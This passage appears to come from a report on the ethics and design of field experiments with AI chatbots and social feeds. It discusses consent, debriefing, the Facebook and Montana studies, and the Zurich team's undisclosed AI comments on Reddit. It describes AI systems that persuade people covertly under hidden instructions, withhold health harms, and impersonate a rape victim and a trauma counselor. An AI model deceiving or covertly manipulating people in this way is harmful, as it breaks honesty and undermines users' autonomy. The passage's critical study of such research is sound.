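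Researchers can archive much of a treatment. Anyone can download and keep a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. DeepSeek V3.2, one of the two models in the covert-chatbot experiment, is available this way. For closed models, researchers can save the instructions, the settings and every conversation, but only the company can keep the model running.

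Researchers who run feed experiments can preserve their own ranking software but not the platform's, though they can keep a record of what the platform's software produced. Stray and colleagues collected the 196 million items that their participants saw, along with 84 million likes, shares and other actions. With such an archive, another team could run a new classifier over the old posts and check whether it would have moved the same ones. The archive can't show how people would react to those posts now. It also contains posts by people who never joined the study, so researchers would have to restrict access.

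Repeated measurement deals with the part that archives can't. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck ran their advertising experiment again and again during a single campaign, with new advertisements each time. Researchers could do the same with chatbots, testing the most widely used model every few months alongside an old model that they keep unchanged. Write E(m, t) for the effect of model m at time t. When the current model changes from m₀ to m₁, the total change in effect is

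E(m₁, 1) − E(m₀, 0) = [E(m₁, 1) − E(m₀, 1)] + [E(m₀, 1) − E(m₀, 0)].

The first bracket is the difference between the models, measured on the same people at the same time. The second is the change in how people respond to the old model, perhaps because they have learned to distrust chatbots or have already heard its arguments. Testing only the latest model at each date would mix the two.

Repetition also increases statistical power. If an effect stays about the same over time, five rounds with 1,260 people per group contain as much information as one study with 6,300 per group. Unlike a single large study in an election year, separate rounds would show whether the effect appears under different conditions.

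For feeds, the nearest equivalent to an unchanged model is a holdout group. Platforms sometimes keep a small random share of users on an old version of a product to measure the combined effect of their changes. If they did this with their ranking algorithms for a year at a time and let outside researchers survey both groups, the researchers could still make the comparison after the algorithm next changed.

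## Ethics review of experiments on people using live systems

A platform can put some of its users in a holdout group without asking anyone's permission. Outside researchers who want to survey those users normally need approval from an ethics committee, which American universities call an institutional review board. The board helps decide what participants are told about a study, which can change both how they use a feed or chatbot and how they answer questions about it.

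### What the US rules cover

The Common Rule, the main US regulation on research on people, applies to research that a participating federal agency conducts or funds. Many universities also apply it, or similar rules, to privately funded work. The rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge.

How closely a board examines a study depends mostly on risk. A study poses minimal risk if the harm or discomfort it might cause is no more likely or severe than what people encounter in daily life or in routine examinations. This standard is awkward for social media, where daily life includes a good deal of abuse, so an experiment that adds a few insults to someone's feed can count as minimal risk.

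Researchers normally need informed consent, meaning that people agree to take part after learning what the study involves. An ethics board can waive this requirement if the study poses minimal risk, could not practicably go ahead otherwise, and would not harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, researchers must then debrief participants by explaining the study to them afterward.

Some low-risk studies are exempt from most of these requirements, though universities usually have someone confirm the exemption. Many surveys qualify, as do "benign behavioral interventions" on adults who agree in advance, provided the intervention is brief, harmless and unlikely to have a significant lasting adverse effect. If researchers deceive participants in such an intervention, it is exempt only if the participants agreed beforehand to be unaware of the study's purpose or misled about it.

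Most internal company tests fall outside the Common Rule because no federal agency funds them. A company can also argue that a test is meant to improve a product, not to produce general knowledge. A platform can therefore alter 100 million feeds immediately, while a university team may wait months for permission to alter 1,000. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer and others have pointed out that people often object to a randomized comparison of two policies even when they would accept either policy for everyone. Their criticism is fair, but it is also a reason to scrutinize the changes companies make without testing them.

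### Facebook and Montana

In January 2012, Facebook ran a week-long experiment on 689,003 users to test whether emotions spread between them. It reduced the number of positive or negative posts in some users' feeds and measured the share of positive and negative words in what users then wrote. When users saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words fell by about 0.1 percentage points, or 0.02 SD. Demand effects cannot explain the result, because users did not know about the experiment and did not answer a survey.

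The paper, published in 2014, treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Cornell University, where one author worked, had decided that its board didn't need to review the study because Facebook had run it and the Cornell researcher saw only the results. Academics, lawyers and politicians objected, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, and Facebook later admitted that it had gone about the study in the wrong way. The journal published an expression of concern about consent and the lack of an opt-out, while noting that a private company didn't have to follow the Common Rule. Facebook then set up a stricter review process, but the reviews were still internal.

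In October 2014, political scientists from Stanford and Dartmouth mailed a "voter information guide" to about 100,000 people in Montana, roughly one in seven registered voters. It bore the state seal and placed candidates in the officially nonpartisan state supreme court election on a scale from liberal to conservative, with Barack Obama and Mitt Romney for comparison. The researchers wanted to see whether such information would increase participation. Dartmouth's review board had approved the project, but the researchers had not submitted it to Stanford's.

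Montana's secretary of state complained that the mailer looked official, and many residents objected to outsiders bringing partisanship into a judicial race. The presidents of both universities sent the recipients an apology. In 2015 the state's commissioner of political practices found that the project had violated campaign registration and reporting laws. A standard review would probably have missed the central problem, the risk to the election, because boards mainly assess risk to participants, and a mailer poses almost none to the person who opens it.

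### The political scientists' principles

The American Political Science Association adopted its *Principles and Guidance for Human Subjects Research* in April 2020, after asking a committee in 2017 to write ethical principles for the field. Under these principles, researchers should generally obtain consent from the people they directly engage, especially if the risk is more than minimal or if those people would plausibly refuse. Researchers therefore can't skip consent merely because they expect participants to refuse.

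APSA considers it deception when researchers don't tell people they are in a study. It allows deception in some cases, but wants researchers to consider whether the study needs it, whether they can debrief participants, and who holds power over whom. Researchers may have more freedom when they study powerful officials or corporations.

APSA says researchers should generally not compromise the integrity of elections and other political processes without the consent of those directly engaged. In its example, researchers place Facebook advertisements copied from real campaigns. This could be acceptable without consent if the advertisements resemble what people usually see, contain nothing false or misleading, and reach too few people to change the result. The Montana mailer would have had trouble meeting any of these conditions.

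These principles are not enforceable, and researchers can depart from them if they explain why in print. APSA's journal *PS* goes a little further, requiring authors to discuss matters such as consent, deception and harm even when a board has ruled their study exempt (APSA, *Research Ethics and Transparency*). EGAP (2020), the network of field experimenters, responded to the committee's report by stressing that political scientists are also citizens with a stake in politics, though citizens seldom run randomized experiments on other people.

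### Undisclosed AI on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to comments that change their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there without disclosing that an AI had written them. Their write-up, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes comments on 1,061 posts. For some of these, a second model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments to infer their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, that model's instructions falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

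The AI's comments earned deltas between 9 and 18 percent of the time, depending on the version, compared with 3 percent for human comments. This is the realistic evidence that survey experiments lack, but it has two weaknesses. The researchers dropped more than half of the posts because the users who wrote them later deleted them, and they compared the AI's comments with whatever people happened to write rather than with randomly assigned human comments.

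The scope of the university's approval is disputed. The write-up says the ethics committee approved the study. The committee had reviewed it in April 2024 as one of four studies in a project. A university spokeswoman quoted by Ho (2025) in *The Washington Post* said the project concerned using AI "to reduce polarization in value-based political discourse." The committee called the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging" and gave the researchers non-binding advice to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The university says the lead researcher left in September 2024 and started the study afterward. In Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, critics say the researchers never sought approval for the move to personalized arguments.

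The researchers told the forum's moderators about the study only after it ended. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the AI accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell worried more about the forum, where people would now wonder whether they were arguing with a bot.

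Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university's ethics commission formally warned the principal investigator, but at first told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. The researchers later apologized and decided not to publish.

The bioethicist Samia Hurst, interviewed in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), accepts that some research has to go ahead without consent. She would require low risk, no alternative method, enough potential knowledge to justify waiving consent, and a prompt debriefing that lets people withdraw their data. She would also have required the moderators' permission, as researchers would ask a school before studying its pupils. By her standards, posing as a trauma therapist probably meant the study was no longer low-risk, since people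 don't share traumatic events in everyday life.

### Guidance since the Reddit study

After the dispute, the University of Zurich committee promised to review studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities before experiments. Its later guidance, *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), requires researchers who deceive participants to explain the deception immediately after data collection. If they collected data covertly, they also need written consent afterward to use it. The guidance doesn't mention online communities or platform rules, so the promised coordination apparently depends on how the committee handles each case.

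*Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) notes that a single study can now fall under many sets of rules, including European data protection law, the EU's Digital Services Act and AI Act, and the platform's terms of service. None of these is a code for AI field experiments. The Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request data from the largest platforms but gives them no right to change what users see. The AI Act generally requires that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and its exemption for scientific research may not cover tests on the public.

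*How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a reanalysis of the Reddit comments, argues that individual consent can miss harm to a community. It suggests consulting communities, disclosing AI authorship and banning impersonation in places meant for deliberation. The ban on impersonation seems the easiest to adopt, since researchers can test an AI's arguments without having it pose as a rape victim. A duty to disclose AI authorship would restrict research much more, because it would rule out any study of whether people are persuaded by AI they take for human.

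### What participants in recent AI studies knew

The main feed and chatbot experiments all asked people to take part, which already separates them from the Facebook and Reddit studies.

| Study | What participants knew | What researchers withheld | Ethics decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months of altered feeds (Stray and colleagues) | They had joined a study and installed a browser extension | Which ranking they had | UC Berkeley approved it |
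| Eight weeks with a covert chatbot (Velez and colleagues) | They might meet persuasive information | The hidden instruction | Yale and Columbia ruled it exempt |
| AI against expert persuaders (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues) | They had joined a study | Whether their partner was human | Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute approved it |

People who dislike what a browser extension does can uninstall it, but the experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues shows the limits of this protection. One arm added hostile posts during a presidential campaign, which the researchers expected to make people colder toward the other party. The posts were real and the increase was modest, so minimal risk is a reasonable description, but the researchers themselves considered the treatment bad for people.

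The exemption for the covert-chatbot study is harder to assess. Velez and colleagues don't say which exempt category the boards used, and eight weeks is long for a "brief" intervention. The study had private funding, which can give universities more latitude. In the exemption's favor, participants had some warning, the hidden instruction was cautious, and a monitoring system alerted the team to sensitive or unsafe exchanges.

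The social media pilot raises a harder question because it concerned health. The slanted chatbot had a hidden instruction not to volunteer any harms to mental health, but to stop its advocacy if someone showed distress. Eight weeks after the first measurement, agreement that scientists consider social media harmful was still about 0.1 SD lower among people assigned to that chatbot. After nine weeks, the effect was no longer significant. The paper's ethics statement describes consent and monitoring but doesn't mention debriefing.

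Other researchers have corrected participants' beliefs before the study ended. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a study that an MIT committee also ruled exempt, the consent form warned that information might be inaccurate. Everyone whose chatbot had argued for a conspiracy theory then completed a corrective debriefing. Correction is easier with a conspiracy theory than with basic income. If a chatbot has used true facts to argue for a policy, there is no error to correct, so researchers can only disclose the slant and present the other side.

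### When disclosure changes the result

Suppose the consent form for a feed experiment says, "We will hide hostile posts to see whether you feel warmer toward the other party." This wording makes demand effects more likely, and people in the comparison group may wonder why they still see hostile posts. A vaguer form reduces both problems, but the consent people give by signing it may cover less than they think.

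Disclosure can also make a real effect smaller. Velez and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which people who saw a chatbot as politically biased, or who had a short lesson in AI literacy, were harder to persuade. A warning about persuasive content could make participants harder to persuade too. The comparison between groups would still be fair, since everyone gets the warning, but the estimated effect could be too low for users who have had no warning.

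Researchers could test whether more specific disclosure weakens the treatment effect by randomizing the consent form. Half the participants would read a general description, and half would read that a chatbot might covertly argue about a policy. If the treatment works equally well in both halves, the extra disclosure has done little damage and future studies should use it. This test needs a large sample. Each half gives an estimate with √2 times the standard error of the full sample, so the difference between the two estimates has twice the full sample's standard error. Detecting a difference as large as the main effect therefore takes four times as many people as detecting the main effect itself.

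#### Consent to a range of treatments

Researchers can list everything that might happen without saying which treatment each person will get. They might explain on the consent form that a feed could contain more or less politics, more or less hostility, or no changes, and that a chatbot might promote an opinion without announcing it. Participants would then have agreed in general terms to being deceived. Both groups would read the same list, so it would not give one group more reason than the other to answer warmly.

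This seems the best default for most feed experiments. It works less well for chatbots, because someone who has read about covert promotion may spend the next eight weeks looking for it. Also, people who dislike the idea will decline, and they may be harder to persuade than those who stay. The list has to be short enough that agreeing to it counts as consent. Facebook's data policy in effect covered any experiment the company wanted to run, which is why so few people accepted it as consent.

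In *Subjects and Scholars' Views on the Ethics of Political Science Field Experiments*, Desposato (2018) asked members of the public and scholars about hypothetical experiments. Both groups disliked deception and the lack of consent. In some cases, half of the respondents said they would rather not be in a typical field experiment without their consent, which casts doubt on the assumption that people would have agreed if asked.

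#### Delayed debriefing

Researchers can withhold a study's purpose from participants and explain it at the end. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), participants knew they would talk to a chatbot that mimics human behavior, but not which conversational strategies it would use. The researchers revealed the strategies in stages during an interview, then offered participants the chance to withdraw their data.

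Delaying the debriefing is a problem when researchers want to know how long an effect lasts. They can't measure its natural decay if they debrief people at once, but if they wait for a final survey at three months, they leave people misled until then. They could randomly assign participants to early or late debriefing, which would at least show whether the explanation removes the effect. It may not remove all of it, because people can hold on to a belief after learning that its basis was invented, as psychologists have known since the 1970s.

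After a debriefing, Hurst would let people opt out of having their data used, whereas the Zurich guidance requires them to opt in if the collection was covert. Far more people would remain in the study under Hurst's rule because many never reply to researchers. Under either rule, the people who withdraw may be those the treatment annoyed most, which would introduce the same bias as ordinary attrition.

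Researchers may be unable to reach online participants afterwards, or may decide that it isn't worthwhile. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) tested the effect of giving awards to Reddit users without their consent. The researchers judged that private messages would not work because users would be unlikely to remember the interaction, and planned instead to post publicly on Reddit when the study was published. That is probably enough for an unexpected award, but it would not be for a covert political argument, because most of the people affected would never see the post.

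#### Opt-in panels

Broockman and colleagues propose recruiting people to a survey panel first and then treating only those who answered. Their main concern is cost, but the design also exposes far fewer people to the treatment. In their example of a canvassing experiment, canvassers using a traditional design must try to reach 400,000 voters, because most don't open the door and only a tenth of voters answer the later survey. If a fifth open the door, 80,000 people have the persuasive conversation. If everyone in the treatment group could be reached and surveyed, the experiment would need only 3,200 participants, 1,600 of whom would have the conversation.

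People on such a panel have agreed to answer surveys, but not necessarily to receive a canvasser's visit. The researchers present the canvasser as unrelated to the survey, which hides the experiment and so reduces demand effects. Using a panel therefore limits how many people receive an undisclosed treatment, but it doesn't mean they have consented to it. Researchers could also ask panel members to sign a general consent form that says they may encounter political messages outside the surveys.

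### Studies that change what they measure

If an experiment finds that an AI system causes a lasting political shift, the experiment has caused that shift in its participants. Researchers can avoid this by using a treatment too weak to affect anyone, but they may then learn little about systems that millions of people use every day.

This conflict is less severe for elections than it sounds, because the number of votes a study could change depends on how many people it treats. If a study treats n people and changes the share who support a policy by δ, the expected number of changed votes is n × δ. In the covert-chatbot study, the estimated effect in an imaginary referendum was 1 percentage point, or about 14 of 1,422 people. The same effect on 50 million users would change 500,000 votes. Researchers can therefore use a study far too small to affect an election to learn about a company that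 could affect one.

Researchers can reduce the political effect further by pushing people in opposite directions, as Velez and colleagues did by arguing against each participant's own view. About 60 percent of participants supported basic income beforehand and 33 percent opposed it. The separate estimates for the two groups give the covert chatbot a net effect on support of about 0.33 × 0.057 − 0.60 × 0.022 ≈ 0.006 SD, which is practically zero. But the overt conversation moved supporters 0.42 SD against basic income and opponents only 0.22 SD toward it. The net effect was 0.33 × 0.22 − 0.60 × 0.42 ≈ −0.18 SD, so participants in that group became noticeably less favorable to basic income overall.

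None of this helps the individual whose opinion changed. Under APSA's guidance, a change of opinion is of little concern if it comes from voluntary and informed participation in a laboratory experiment, even if it later changes a vote. That is reasonable when people know that someone will try to persuade them. The covert group's participation was voluntary but only partly informed, so the guidance fits it less well. The overt conversation had a much larger effect, but no one knows how long that effect lasted in people who had come to chat and earn $10, because the team dropped its last survey.

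#### People who never agreed

When a researcher's ranking moves a post down a participant's feed, the post's author loses a reader without having consented to the study. With about a thousand participants spread across a large platform, the loss to any one author is tiny. The harm would grow if researchers changed the feeds of a whole city or community, which they would need to do to measure how users affect each other. No team could obtain consent from everyone whose posts, friends or local election might be affected.

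Hurst's rule about communities is a partial answer, since moderators or the operators of a feed could agree on behalf of their members and give notice so that people can leave. This works much better for a forum with active moderators than for a city. Moderators also have their own interests and might refuse a study that could embarrass them. APSA says researchers do not need an institution's permission for research critical of it, but they may still need permission from the individuals they deal with.

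Voters outside a study have no representative whom researchers could ask for permission. Limiting the number of participants in any one constituency is a better safeguard than avoiding the last weeks before an election, because for many research questions those weeks matter most. If a study treats 500 people in a district and could plausibly change the votes of 5 percent of them, it could change 25 votes. Researchers can compare that number with the district's usual margin of victory before they begin.

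### Who decides that less polarized is better

Researchers who try to reduce polarization are deciding for other people what counts as an improvement. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that this raises serious ethical and political questions. They say they want to make conflict constructive instead of destructive, not eliminate it or enforce consensus. Supporters can add that the feeling thermometer treats the parties alike, and that no ranking is neutral. A platform that ranks posts by clicks has also made a choice for its users, usually without asking them or publishing the results.

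Daniel Kreiss and Shannon McGregor have argued that research on polarization neglects inequality. Movements for racial equality have often been polarizing, and calm may help those who benefit from the existing order. On this view, anger at a party can be a justified response to what the party does, so it is not obviously an improvement when someone becomes 10 degrees warmer toward politicians who want to take away their rights.

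A change to a feed can also affect political parties unequally even if it shifts everyone's feelings by the same amount. Suppose a calmer feed makes hostile partisans 1 percentage point less likely to vote, and one party has 2 million of them while the other has 1 million. The first party would lose 20,000 votes and the second would lose 10,000. An experiment that reports only average warmth would not reveal this difference.

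Choosing to measure polarization seems easy to defend. Researchers have to measure something, and a reader who thinks hostility is sometimes justified can still learn from the result. But using the result to redesign everyone's feed takes more authority than a research team has. Desposato's respondents reacted especially badly to missing consent when a study's aims were normatively ambiguous, and reducing anger at politicians is such an aim.

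Researchers could better justify the goal if they named it in the consent form, at least as one of several possibilities, and reported turnout, donations and effects on each party alongside warmth. Letting users choose a calmer feed would remove much of the objection, but an experiment on volunteers would give researchers less evidence about people who would not choose one.
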